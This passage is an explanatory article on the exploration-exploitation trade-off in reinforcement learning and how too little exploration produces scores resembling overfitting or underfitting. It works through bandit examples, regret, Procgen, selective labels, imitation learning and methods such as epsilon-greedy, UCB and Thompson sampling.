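# The exploration-exploitation trade-off in reinforcement learning and its resemblance to overfitting and underfitting

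## What do exploration, exploitation, overfitting and underfitting mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more, without being told which actions are correct. Its actions produce the data it learns from, so it keeps having to choose between repeating what has worked so far (exploitation) and trying something else that might work better (exploration). Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

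Overfitting and underfitting are terms from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones, and underfits when it fails to fit even the training examples. The terms often appear alongside exploration and exploitation because an agent that explores too little can end up with scores that resemble those of an overfitted or underfitted model.

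### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment produces a reward (a number) and a new state. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

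The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Authors write it in slightly different ways, but a common form is a tuple of six parts:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, p_0, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on how the designer describes the state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is a single camera image. The robot can be moving at different speeds in two identical images, so the same action can have different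 results, and the image alone is not a Markov state.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is its rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state is deterministic. The return is the total discounted reward of an episode,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

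$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and any randomness in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 then counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to be quick. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

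The objective is to maximize the return rather than the next reward because actions have delayed consequences. One of Bista's examples is a drone that serves as a flying mobile-phone mast. When its battery is low, hovering over a dense crowd of users gives the highest immediate reward, but flying off to recharge may give more reward over the whole mission.

### Exploration and exploitation

An agent exploits when it chooses the action with the highest current estimated value, and explores when it chooses a different action for the information it may provide. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the example of someone who moves to a new neighbourhood and, after some trial and error, finds a route to the supermarket. Walking that route every time is exploitation. Trying a different street is exploration, which takes extra time today but may reveal a shorter route for later trips. Whether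 the detour is worth it depends partly on how long the person will live there.

The problem is hard because a learner sees only the results of the choices it makes. A doctor who prescribes one treatment sees how the patient responds to it but learns nothing directly about the others. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that each decision serves two purposes, reducing uncertainty about the environment and performing well given what the learner already knows.

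The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which this difficulty arises. A gambler faces $K$ slot machines, also known as "one-armed bandits". Machine $a$ has an average payout $\mu_a$ that the gambler does not know. Pulling a machine's arm gives a random payout and does not change the machines, so the problem is an MDP with only one state. The gambler wants to collect as much as possible over $T$ pulls, which means finding the best machine without wasting too many pulls on the others.

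Regret measures the waste. It is the reward lost compared with always acting optimally. If $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best machine and $a_t$ the machine chosen at pull $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})\Big]$$

Exploitation alone can leave a gambler playing the worse machine forever. Suppose machine A pays one coin on 40% of pulls and machine B pays one coin on 60%. The gambler tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the better average so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays on its first pull and B does not. B's average is then zero, and A's can never fall to zero, so the gambler always plays A. Further play can't correct the mistake because it yields data only about A. Compared with always playing B, the gambler loses 0.2 coins per pull on average, or about 200 over 1,000 pulls. A gambler who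 always chooses at random loses 0.1 coins per pull on average, or about 100 over 1,000 pulls.

Murphy distinguishes this cumulative regret from simple regret, which measures only how far the final choice falls short of the best one. Somebody who trains an agent in a simulator, where bad episodes waste only computing time, may care mostly about simple regret. A hospital testing treatments on patients also has to consider how those patients fare during the trial.

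### Overfitting and underfitting

In supervised learning, a model learns from a training set of examples with their correct answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". A loss function measures the model's error on these examples. The researcher then measures the error on a test set of photographs not used in training. Both sets usually come from the same source.

A model that makes errors on 1% of the training photographs and 30% of the test photographs is overfitted. It has learned peculiarities of the training set that don't apply to other photographs, perhaps to the point of memorising individual pictures. A model with error rates of 35% and 36% is underfitted because it has not captured the pattern even in the examples it trained on. The usual causes are a model too simple for the task or training that stopped too early.

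The generalisation gap in supervised learning is the test error minus the training error. It is large for an overfitted model and tiny for an underfitted one, so the gap alone cannot show whether a model is good. For example, a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

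Carrying the terms over to reinforcement learning takes one substitution. Return replaces error, and since a high return is good where a high error is bad, the signs flip:

| Pattern | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit | Low training error, low test error | High training return, high test return |
| Overfitting | Low training error, high test error | High training return, low test return |
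| Underfitting | High training error, high test error | Low training return, low test return |

Training return is the agent's return on the environments it trained on, and test return is its return on environments or starting points held out from training. In reinforcement learning, the generalisation gap is training return minus test return. As in supervised learning, a small gap doesn't guarantee good performance, since a policy that acts at random will probably score about equally badly in training and testing. The size of the gap also means little if the test environments give rewards on a different scale. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by their test performance on specific kinds of problem, with the gap as a supplement.

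The table sorts scores, but the same score can have different causes. A low training return may come from a network that is too small, as in supervised learning, or from an agent that never tried the behaviour that earns the reward.

### Why many benchmarks cannot show a gap

For much of its history, reinforcement learning had no equivalent of a test set. Researchers trained an agent on an Atari video game, or on a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and reported its score on the same game or task. When the training and test environments are identical, the generalisation gap is always zero, whatever the agent has learned. An agent could have memorised one successful sequence of moves, and no one could have told from the reported score.

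Small changes to the environment can reveal overfitting. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies in which policies performed badly on slightly altered versions of their training environment, or failed when only the random seed that sets the starting conditions was new. Experiments in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show the same problem on four MuJoCo tasks. The agents trained on one fixed version of each task using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Their training return rose steadily, but their return on versions with altered physical parameters improved early on and then became unstable or stopped improving.

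An agent in a single environment still has to generalise. Most environments have far too many states for the agent to visit them all, so it must act sensibly in states it has never seen. Murphy distinguishes this generalisation across the states of one MDP from generalisation across different MDPs, and regards both as important. A benchmark with one environment mixes the first kind into the training score and does not measure the second.

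### Contextual MDPs and Procgen

To measure generalisation across environments, researchers need a family of related environments that they can split into training and test sets. The standard formalism is the contextual MDP, which adds a context $c$ to the ordinary MDP. The environment draws $c$ at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. *Explore-Go* (2024) defines the full state as a pair made up of the context and an underlying state that changes from step to step. The context can alter almost anything about the task, including the starting position, the effects of actions, the rewards and what the agent sees. In a video game, the context might be the level. In a medical example from Kirk and colleagues, it is the patient, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

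The researcher picks one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. If $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the gap is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{train}}}\big[G(\pi, c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{test}}}\big[G(\pi, c)\big]$$

The agent gets no further training on the test contexts, a condition that the literature calls zero-shot.

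Procgen, the standard benchmark of this kind, was introduced by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. A number called the seed determines a level's layout and artwork, and where and when its characters appear. Each game is thus one contextual MDP, with the seed as the context. The agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image of the screen, but not the seed, and picks one of 15 actions.

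Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels of a game in its easy setting or 500 in its hard setting, then testing on the full range of levels. That range is practically unlimited, so nearly every test level is new to the agent. The 200-level version, with 25 million training steps, has become the usual protocol.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels of the Procgen games. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on training and test levels alike, which matches the underfitting row of the table. In many of the games, past a certain number of levels, training return rose as the set grew, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set commonly lowers training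 performance because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mixture of levels acting as an unplanned curriculum.

Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to imitate the old single-environment benchmarks. The agent played the levels in a fixed order, moving to the next when it completed one and starting again from the first when it failed. It rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training return alone would have suggested steady progress. But shuffling the levels at test time showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

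Procgen's games are designed to be learnable by ordinary algorithms without a special reward for exploring, although some can be made harder to explore. In its default form, Procgen is therefore better for detecting overfitting than for detecting an agent's failure to find good behaviour in the first place.

### One cause, two patterns

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on generalisation in reinforcement learning as the study of whether an agent learns principles that transfer or merely memorises its experience. Some recent work treats exploration as a way to learn such principles. The connection is easiest to see in the example of the new neighbourhood. A newcomer who settles on the first route to the supermarket may never discover that another takes half the time, so every trip is slower than necessary and the "training return" is low. Another newcomer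 happens to find the shortest route at once, and every trip goes well until roadworks close the street. This person does not know a way round because they have walked nowhere else.

Both explored too little. The slow walker's scores resemble underfitting and the lucky one's resemble overfitting, though neither has a model that is too simple or too complex for the task. The questions for reinforcement learning agents are when too little exploration produces each pattern, and whether the resemblance to overfitting and underfitting extends beyond the scores.

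## Why does supervised learning have no exploration problem?

A model that learns to label photographs has no exploration problem, because its data does not depend on its answers. Each photograph comes with its correct label, whatever the model guesses, and its guesses do not change which photographs are in the training set. In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives a reward only for the action it took, and its actions affect which states it sees next.

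### Labels and rewards

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. The label "cat" determines the score of all ten possible answers, since "cat" is right and the other nine are wrong. Researchers call this full feedback. Even if the model gave "cat" a probability of 1%, the training algorithm can compute exactly how the model's answer should change.

Now replace the label with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model answers "dog" and receives 0, which rules out "dog" and leaves nine candidates. The feedback is partial because it covers only the answer the model gave. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, point out that replacing labels with rewards can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task, although the result is a harder problem. There is no general way to do the reverse.

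One reason is that a learner cannot tell from a reward alone whether its action was the best one available. A reward of 0.7 is excellent if the alternatives give 0.2 and poor if one of them gives 0.9. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking up a name in a telephone directory, where the reader recognises the right entry on sight and can stop. To find out which of two actions is better, a learner has to try both, including the worse one.

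The two kinds of feedback also differ in how strongly they correct a model that is badly wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, and $\nabla p$ the change in its parameters that would raise $p$ fastest. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, training on the label moves the parameters in proportion to $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, while training on expected reward moves them in proportion to $\nabla p$, so the label's correction is larger when the model is almost never right. With rewards, the correction has to come from sampled answers that are correct. If $p$ is 0.001 and the model tries 16 answers, there is a 98% chance that all 16 are wrong, in which case the standard estimate of the update is zero.

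### A bandit with partial and full feedback

The loss from partial feedback is easy to calculate for a two-armed bandit. Arm A pays one coin with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6. Like the gambler with the two slot machines, the learner tries each arm once and then always chooses the arm with the higher average payout so far. Researchers call this rule greedy.

The probability that A pays on its first pull and B does not is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Like the gambler, the learner then plays A forever, earning on average 0.1 fewer coins per pull than B would give. Over 1,000 pulls, this outcome adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 coins to the expected regret. Ties raise the total. For instance, if neither arm pays at first and the learner picks at random until one does, that arm keeps the lead permanently, and 45% of the time it is A.

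Suppose instead that the learner has the same unlucky start but sees what both arms would have paid in every round. It doesn't need to explore deliberately, because it keeps learning about B even while it plays A. In any later round, B pays and A does not with probability 0.3, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2, so B's total gains on A's by 0.1 coins per round on average. If the learner breaks ties at random, it will play A for about 35 more rounds on average before B's lead is permanent. The bad start costs it about 3.5 coins, compared with about 100 over 1,000 pulls for the learner who sees only the chosen arm.

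Foster and Rakhlin likewise attribute the greedy learner's failure to partial feedback, not to the decisions being sequential. With full feedback, the greedy rule would amount to ordinary supervised learning, which picks whatever fits the data best. Even for the best algorithms, regret grows with roughly the square root of the number of options under partial feedback, because the learner has to try them all, but only with the logarithm of that number under full feedback.

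Taking more than one initial sample of each arm makes a permanent mistake less likely but still possible. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* describes proofs that the greedy rule fails with substantial probability even after many initial samples.

 The 2026 paper concludes that some chance of permanent failure is the typical case for bandits with a finite set of arms.

The exceptions are problems in which results from one arm also carry information about the others. Suppose the learner knows in advance that the two arms' payout rates add up to 1.1. After enough pulls of A, it learns that A pays 0.5, so B must pay 0.6, and it switches to B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when greedy learning succeeds in problems with a finite set of possible payout patterns. The condition is that there is no "decoy", an alternative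 pattern in which a worse arm would be the best one while paying exactly what it pays in reality. Without the rule about the sum, a world where A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.3 is a decoy for this bandit, because no number of pulls of A can distinguish it from the real one. If a decoy exists, the greedy learner has some chance, possibly very small, of being stuck on the worse arm forever. If there is none, any sensible algorithm will do well.

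Varied cases can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical history. If patients differ enough, each treatment will look best for some of them, so the greedy rule tries every treatment. Slivkins and colleagues report that this works when the contexts are diverse enough and the reward is a linear function of them. When the learner can assume only that similar contexts have similar rewards, the greedy rule fails on almost all problems.

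Control engineers had met the same conflict decades earlier. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what he called dual control, in which a controller must run a system whose characteristics it does not know, as well as current knowledge allows, while testing the system to control it better later. A heating controller in a new building, for example, might let a room cool for an hour to measure how fast it loses heat. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final decision, gives the best balance in principle, but the calculation is often impractical.

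### Where the policy enters the data

The bandit has only one state, so it leaves out the other difference from supervised learning, the effect of the agent's actions on the states it sees. That difference is visible when the two objectives stand side by side. With $\theta$ for the parameters that training adjusts, they are

$$\text{Supervised:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(y, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

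$$\text{Reinforcement:}\quad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In the supervised objective, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, $L$ is the loss and $D$ is the fixed distribution of examples. The parameters appear only inside the loss. In the reinforcement learning objective, $\tau$ is a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and the parameters appear in the distribution that produces it:

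$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ appears in this product at every step. If it gives an action zero probability, every trajectory containing that action also has zero probability, so the agent collects no data about the action or any state reachable only through it.

An agent is learning a video game in which a door leads to a room full of treasure and a few coins lie in front of the door. If it starts by opening the door in 1% of episodes, it will visit the room about ten times in 1,000 episodes. Suppose it dies on those visits, while the coins reliably give a small reward. Training then makes it collect coins more often, and it now opens the door in only 0.1% of episodes. The next 1,000 episodes include about one visit to the room, so the agent gets less data about the room just when it needs more. By contrast,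 a model trained on a fixed collection of photographs gets the same number of owl examples however badly it classifies owls.

Letting the policy shape the data also has an advantage, because a fairly competent agent spends its time in the states that matter. Most states in a large environment are irrelevant to good play, so a fixed data set that covered every state equally would waste most of its examples.

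One of these two differences can exist without the other. For tasks with one correct answer, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* draws the questions from the same fixed distribution in both objectives. The policy then doesn't affect which questions come up, but it still determines which answers get scored.

### Missing coverage as an extra source of error

The error of a supervised model has three usual sources. Write $E(f)$ for the expected error of a model $f$ on new examples. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f_F$ the best model in the class that the researcher has chosen, $f_n$ the model in that class with the lowest error on $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ the model that training actually produces. Then

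$$E(\hat f) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{limited model class}} + \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f_F)}_{\text{finite data}} + \underbrace{E(\hat f)-E(f_n)}_{\text{imperfect optimisation}}$$

Underfitting comes mostly from a limited model class or imperfect optimisation, so a larger model, or longer or better training, can reduce it. Overfitting comes mostly from finite data, so more examples from $D$ can reduce it.

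An agent has all of these problems and can also lack coverage. The learner stuck on arm A has only the coverage problem. Its model consists of two averages, which can represent any pair of payout rates, and computing an average involves no optimisation error. After a million pulls of A, its estimate of A's payout will almost certainly be within 0.002 of the truth. It still loses 0.1 coins per pull, because its estimate of B rests on a single pull. More data from the same policy would not improve that estimate, because the policy pulls only A.

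François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the shortfall of a learned policy into two parts. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\pi_D$ the policy learned from a data set $D$ of recorded transitions, and $\pi_{D_\infty}$ the policy learned from an unlimited amount of such data. Averaged over possible data sets,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_D} = \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}\big)}_{\text{asymptotic bias}} + \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_{D_\infty}} - V^{\pi_D}\big)}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

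Asymptotic bias is the part of the agent's shortfall that would remain even with unlimited data, for example because the designer removed a feature that distinguishes two important states. Overfitting is the part due to limited data.

François-Lavet and colleagues illustrate overfitting with a small grid world. Leaving the grid on the left always gives a reward of 0.6. An attempt to leave on the right succeeds only 25% of the time, with a reward of 1. Going left is better, since it yields 0.6 every three steps against 1 every six steps on average. But suppose the data set contains exactly one try of each action in each state. There are three squares on the right-hand edge, and there is about a 58% chance that at least one of them succeeded on its only try. The exit on the right then looks certain to succeed, and an agent that relies on the data will go there. More tries of each action would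 reveal the true rate of 25%.

More data is a sure remedy here only because of how they define the data set. Its transitions come from a fixed distribution in which every action in every state has a probability above zero, so "unlimited data" means unlimited tries of everything. This is a reasonable choice for their purpose, which is to study learning from a limited data set, and they discuss exploration in a separate chapter. But it assumes missing coverage away. To include it, let $\pi_{\beta,\infty}$ be the policy that the agent would learn from unlimited data collected by its own behaviour $\beta$. The shortfall then has three parts:

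$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_D} = \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}\big)}_{\text{asymptotic bias}} + \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_{D_\infty}} - V^{\pi_{\beta,\infty}}\big)}_{\text{missing coverage}} + \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_{\beta,\infty}} - V^{\pi_D}\big)}_{\text{finite data}}$$

For the learner stuck on A, the bias and finite-data terms are zero and the coverage term is 0.1 coins per pull.

Missing coverage and finite data are harder to tell apart in practice than in the formula. If a policy takes an action once in 10,000 pulls on average, the action's probability is above zero, so in theory enough data will reveal its value. But in 1,000 pulls, there is about a 90% chance that the agent never takes it. An agent with a limited budget can learn the action's value only if its policy takes the action often enough within that budget.

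### Active learning, selective labels and imitation

Several problems close to supervised learning lack one or both of its protections:

| Setting | Does feedback cover options not chosen? | Do the learner's choices affect its data? | Do mistakes while learning have a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Yes | No | No |
| Active learning | Yes | Yes, it picks the examples to label | Only a wasted label |
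| Selective labels | Only for accepted cases | Yes, rejected cases have no label | Yes |
| Imitation learning with DAgger | Yes, an expert names the right action | Yes, it determines the states visited | Depends on the task |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Depends on the task |

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a human should label. A hospital might have 100,000 scans but only enough money for specialists to label 1,000 of them, so it would rather not pay for labels on scans that the model already classifies well. Coverage can fail here too, because a model that requests labels only for scans it is unsure about may never request one for a rare disease that it confidently classifies as healthy. Barto and Dietterich say that supervised learning involves no conflict between exploring and exploiting, except in active learning. Even there the conflict is mild, because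 the learner can still use each label to score every possible answer. The learner also earns no reward during training, as Foster and Rakhlin note, so it can spend its whole labelling budget on exploration.

Learning from selective labels, where the outcome is known only for cases that received a particular decision, is much closer to a bandit problem. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans, and an employer finds out how well candidates perform only if it hires them. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh et al., 2021) treats lending as a contextual bandit with two actions. Accepting an applicant earns 1 if they repay the loan and −1 if they do not, and rejecting one always earns 0.

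The lender collects data that can correct wrongful acceptances, but not wrongful rejections. Suppose its model overestimates a group in which only 30% would repay. The lender grants the loans, loses 0.4 per loan on average, and soon has enough defaults on record to correct the model. If the model instead predicts that 40% of a group would repay when the true figure is 80%, the lender rejects them all and never sees the repayments that would show the prediction was wrong. Pacchiano and colleagues describe false acceptances as self-correcting and false rejections as self-fulfilling. As a remedy, before deciding on each new applicant, they train the model as if that applicant had already repaid.

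Retraining on accepted applicants can even make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an example in which all applicants would repay, 90% of them are type −1, and 10% are type +1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum $B$. It predicts that an applicant of type $x$ will repay with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The lender accepts anyone whose score $\theta x$ is at least 0.

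With labels for everyone, the best permitted value is $\theta = 0$, and the lender accepts all applicants. But if the lender starts with any $\theta$ above 0, it accepts only type +1. All of them repay, so the best fit to this record is the maximum, $\theta = B$. If $B$ is 5, the retrained model gives type −1 a repayment probability below 1%, although all of them would repay. Its predictions for the applicants it accepts are almost perfect, so nothing in its own data looks wrong. The example depends on a very rigid model, in which evidence that one type repays lowers the estimate for the other. A model with a separate estimate for each type would still not correct the rejections, because it would have no evidence about type −1.

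Testing a model only on accepted cases leaves out the same cases as training only on them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common practice in which lenders train and evaluate models as if accepted applicants were the whole population, and warns that the evaluation can be highly misleading. An ordinary held-out test set would reveal overfitting, but it will not reveal this error if it also contains only accepted applicants.

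A lender can account for missing labels without granting more loans. Valdrighi and colleagues set upper and lower bounds on the probability that a rejected applicant would have repaid, then train the model against the worst case within those bounds. In a simulated lending task, the resulting model closely matched one trained on every label. The method needs reasonably tight bounds, so a lender that knows almost nothing about rejected applicants gains little from it.

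Selective labels combine partial feedback with data that depends on the learner, which is enough to create a true exploration problem in what looks like supervised learning. The basic lending problem has no sequence of states, because rejecting one applicant does not change who applies next. If applicants alter their finances to meet the lender's criteria, as in the wider setting that Valdrighi and colleagues study, the problem moves closer to full reinforcement learning.

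In imitation learning, the learner trains on an expert's recorded decisions, such as a human driver's steering, with the expert's action as the label for each state. But once the learner is driving, its steering affects what it sees next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. A small steering error by the learner takes the car to a position that the training data barely covers, where another error is more likely. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it trained on, although the right answer for each input stays the same.

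Errors can multiply quickly. Suppose the learner errs on 1% of the states that the expert visits, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If it always stayed in states like the expert's, it would average one error per drive. If instead its first error leads it into unfamiliar states and it errs at every step from then on, it would average about 37.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") in 2011 to deal with this. The learner drives, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the training set, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The training data comes to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, such as the edge of the road. DAgger's data therefore depends on the policy, as in reinforcement learning, but the learner never has to try an action to find out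 whether it is good, because the expert names the right action even if the learner has never taken it. A reinforcement learning agent has no such expert, so it can learn the value of steering back to the middle only by trying it.

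## How do agents balance exploration and exploitation, and what does too much exploration cost?

Without an expert to name the right action, a learner has to use some of its choices to find it. Exploration methods differ in what triggers those choices and when they end. The differences are easy to calculate for the bandit from the previous section, where arm A pays one coin with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6. Each pull of A earns 0.1 fewer coins on average than a pull of B.

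### Exploring at a fixed rate or on a schedule

The ε-greedy rule adds a little chance to the greedy one. With probability ε the learner picks one of the $K$ arms at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest average so far:

$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest average} \\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With two arms and ε = 0.1, the learner pulls the lower-rated arm on 5% of pulls. Because it keeps sampling both arms, an unlucky start can't trap it on the worse one. But even after it ranks them correctly, it keeps losing an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 coins per pull, which is 5 coins over 1,000 pulls and 5,000 over a million. It explores at random regardless of its results, so it doesn't explore less as it learns more.

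The usual remedy is to let ε decay, for example as $\varepsilon_t = \min(1, 100/t)$ at pull $t$. The learner chooses at random for the first 100 pulls and less and less often afterwards. The random choices cost about 16 coins over the first 1,000 pulls, more than with a fixed ε of 0.1, but only about 51 coins over a million. If ε decays too fast, the learner explores too little. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t^2$, it makes fewer than two random choices on average, however long it runs, so it can get stuck choosing A almost as easily as the greedy learner. The right speed depends on the gap between the arms' average payoffs, which the learner does not know.

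Explore-then-commit puts all the exploration at the start. The learner pulls each arm $m$ times and then plays the one with the better average for the rest of its $T$ pulls. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two arms, its expected regret is

$$m\Delta + (T-2m)\,\Delta\,P(\text{wrong arm})$$

The first term is the price of exploring and the second the price of stopping too early. For the bandit with $T$ = 1,000, a normal approximation gives:

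| Pulls of each arm ($m$) | Cost of exploring | Chance of committing to A | Expected cost of committing to A | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 24% | 22.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 6.1 | 16 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 40 |

About 100 pulls of each arm is best here, but for a horizon of 10,000 pulls the best number is about 275 per arm. The best number therefore depends on the horizon as well as the gap.

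### Exploring where the estimates are uncertain

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, lets the data decide how much to explore. At pull $t$ the learner chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average payout so far, $N_a$ the number of times the learner has pulled it and $c$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With $c$ = 1, it is 0.68 for an arm with 10 of the first 100 pulls, 0.26 for one with 100 of the first 1,000, and 0.10 for one with 1,000 of the first 10,000.

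An arm's bonus shrinks as the learner pulls it and slowly grows while the learner ignores it. Suppose A pays on its first pull and B does not, which traps a greedy learner. As the learner keeps pulling A, A's bonus falls and B's rises, so the learner will usually return to B within about ten pulls. Exploration never stops, but it becomes rare. If the averages are close to the true rates, the learner pulls A, the worse arm, about 190 times in the first 1,000 pulls and only about 1,300 times in the first million. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls, which is the best possible rate.

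Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933, gets a similar effect from randomness. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate. At each pull, it draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the arm with the higher value. For arms that pay one coin or nothing, the Beta distribution with parameters $1+\text{successes}$ and $1+\text{failures}$ is a convenient choice.

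After the same unlucky start, B's draw has a 1 in 6 chance of beating A's, in which case the learner tries B on the next pull. After 100 pulls of each arm with typical results, it picks A about 8% of the time. After 1,000 pulls of each, it picks A about 3 times in a million. The learner explores because the distributions are wide, and it explores less as they narrow.

### Regret during learning and regret afterwards

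These calculations count every coin lost along the way, so exploring and earning compete for the same pulls. The trade-off is softer for simple regret, which counts only the final choice. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of tests of face creams, where only the formula that goes on sale matters. In symbols, the simple regret is

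$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

where $J_n$ is the arm that the learner recommends after $n$ pulls.

A method that is very good at one kind of regret cannot be equally good at the other. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a method guarantees cumulative regret of order $g(n)$ on every bandit with coin payouts, then on some bandits its simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,g(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms and $D$ a constant that depends on the bandit. The proof covers bandits with three or more arms. UCB's cumulative regret is logarithmic, so its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. Dividing the pulls equally gives a cumulative regret proportional to $n$, but its simple regret falls exponentially. The reason is that UCB pulls inferior arms so rarely that misleading results can survive for a long time.

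In the two-armed bandit, a learner that divides 1,000 pulls equally loses 50 coins and then has about a 0.07% chance of recommending A, the worse arm. If it instead divides them as UCB does, with about 190 for A, it loses 19 coins but has roughly a 0.7% chance of recommending A.

Pulling clearly inferior arms is wasteful even when the goal is low simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues found that with small or moderate budgets, methods designed for low cumulative regret can beat dividing pulls equally among the arms, because they concentrate on the most promising ones. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, a method designed for low simple regret that drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each phase.

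Researchers who train an agent in a simulator can let it act randomly during training and turn off the randomness for testing. But the training data still comes from the exploring policy, so too much exploration can also make the final policy worse.

### Bonuses for novelty

UCB needs a count for every option, which works for two arms but not for a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. Novelty bonuses adapt the idea. The agent trains on $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the reward from the environment and $i_t$ is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If the states are few enough to count, the bonus can be

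$$i_t = \frac{1}{n(s)} \quad\text{or}\quad i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

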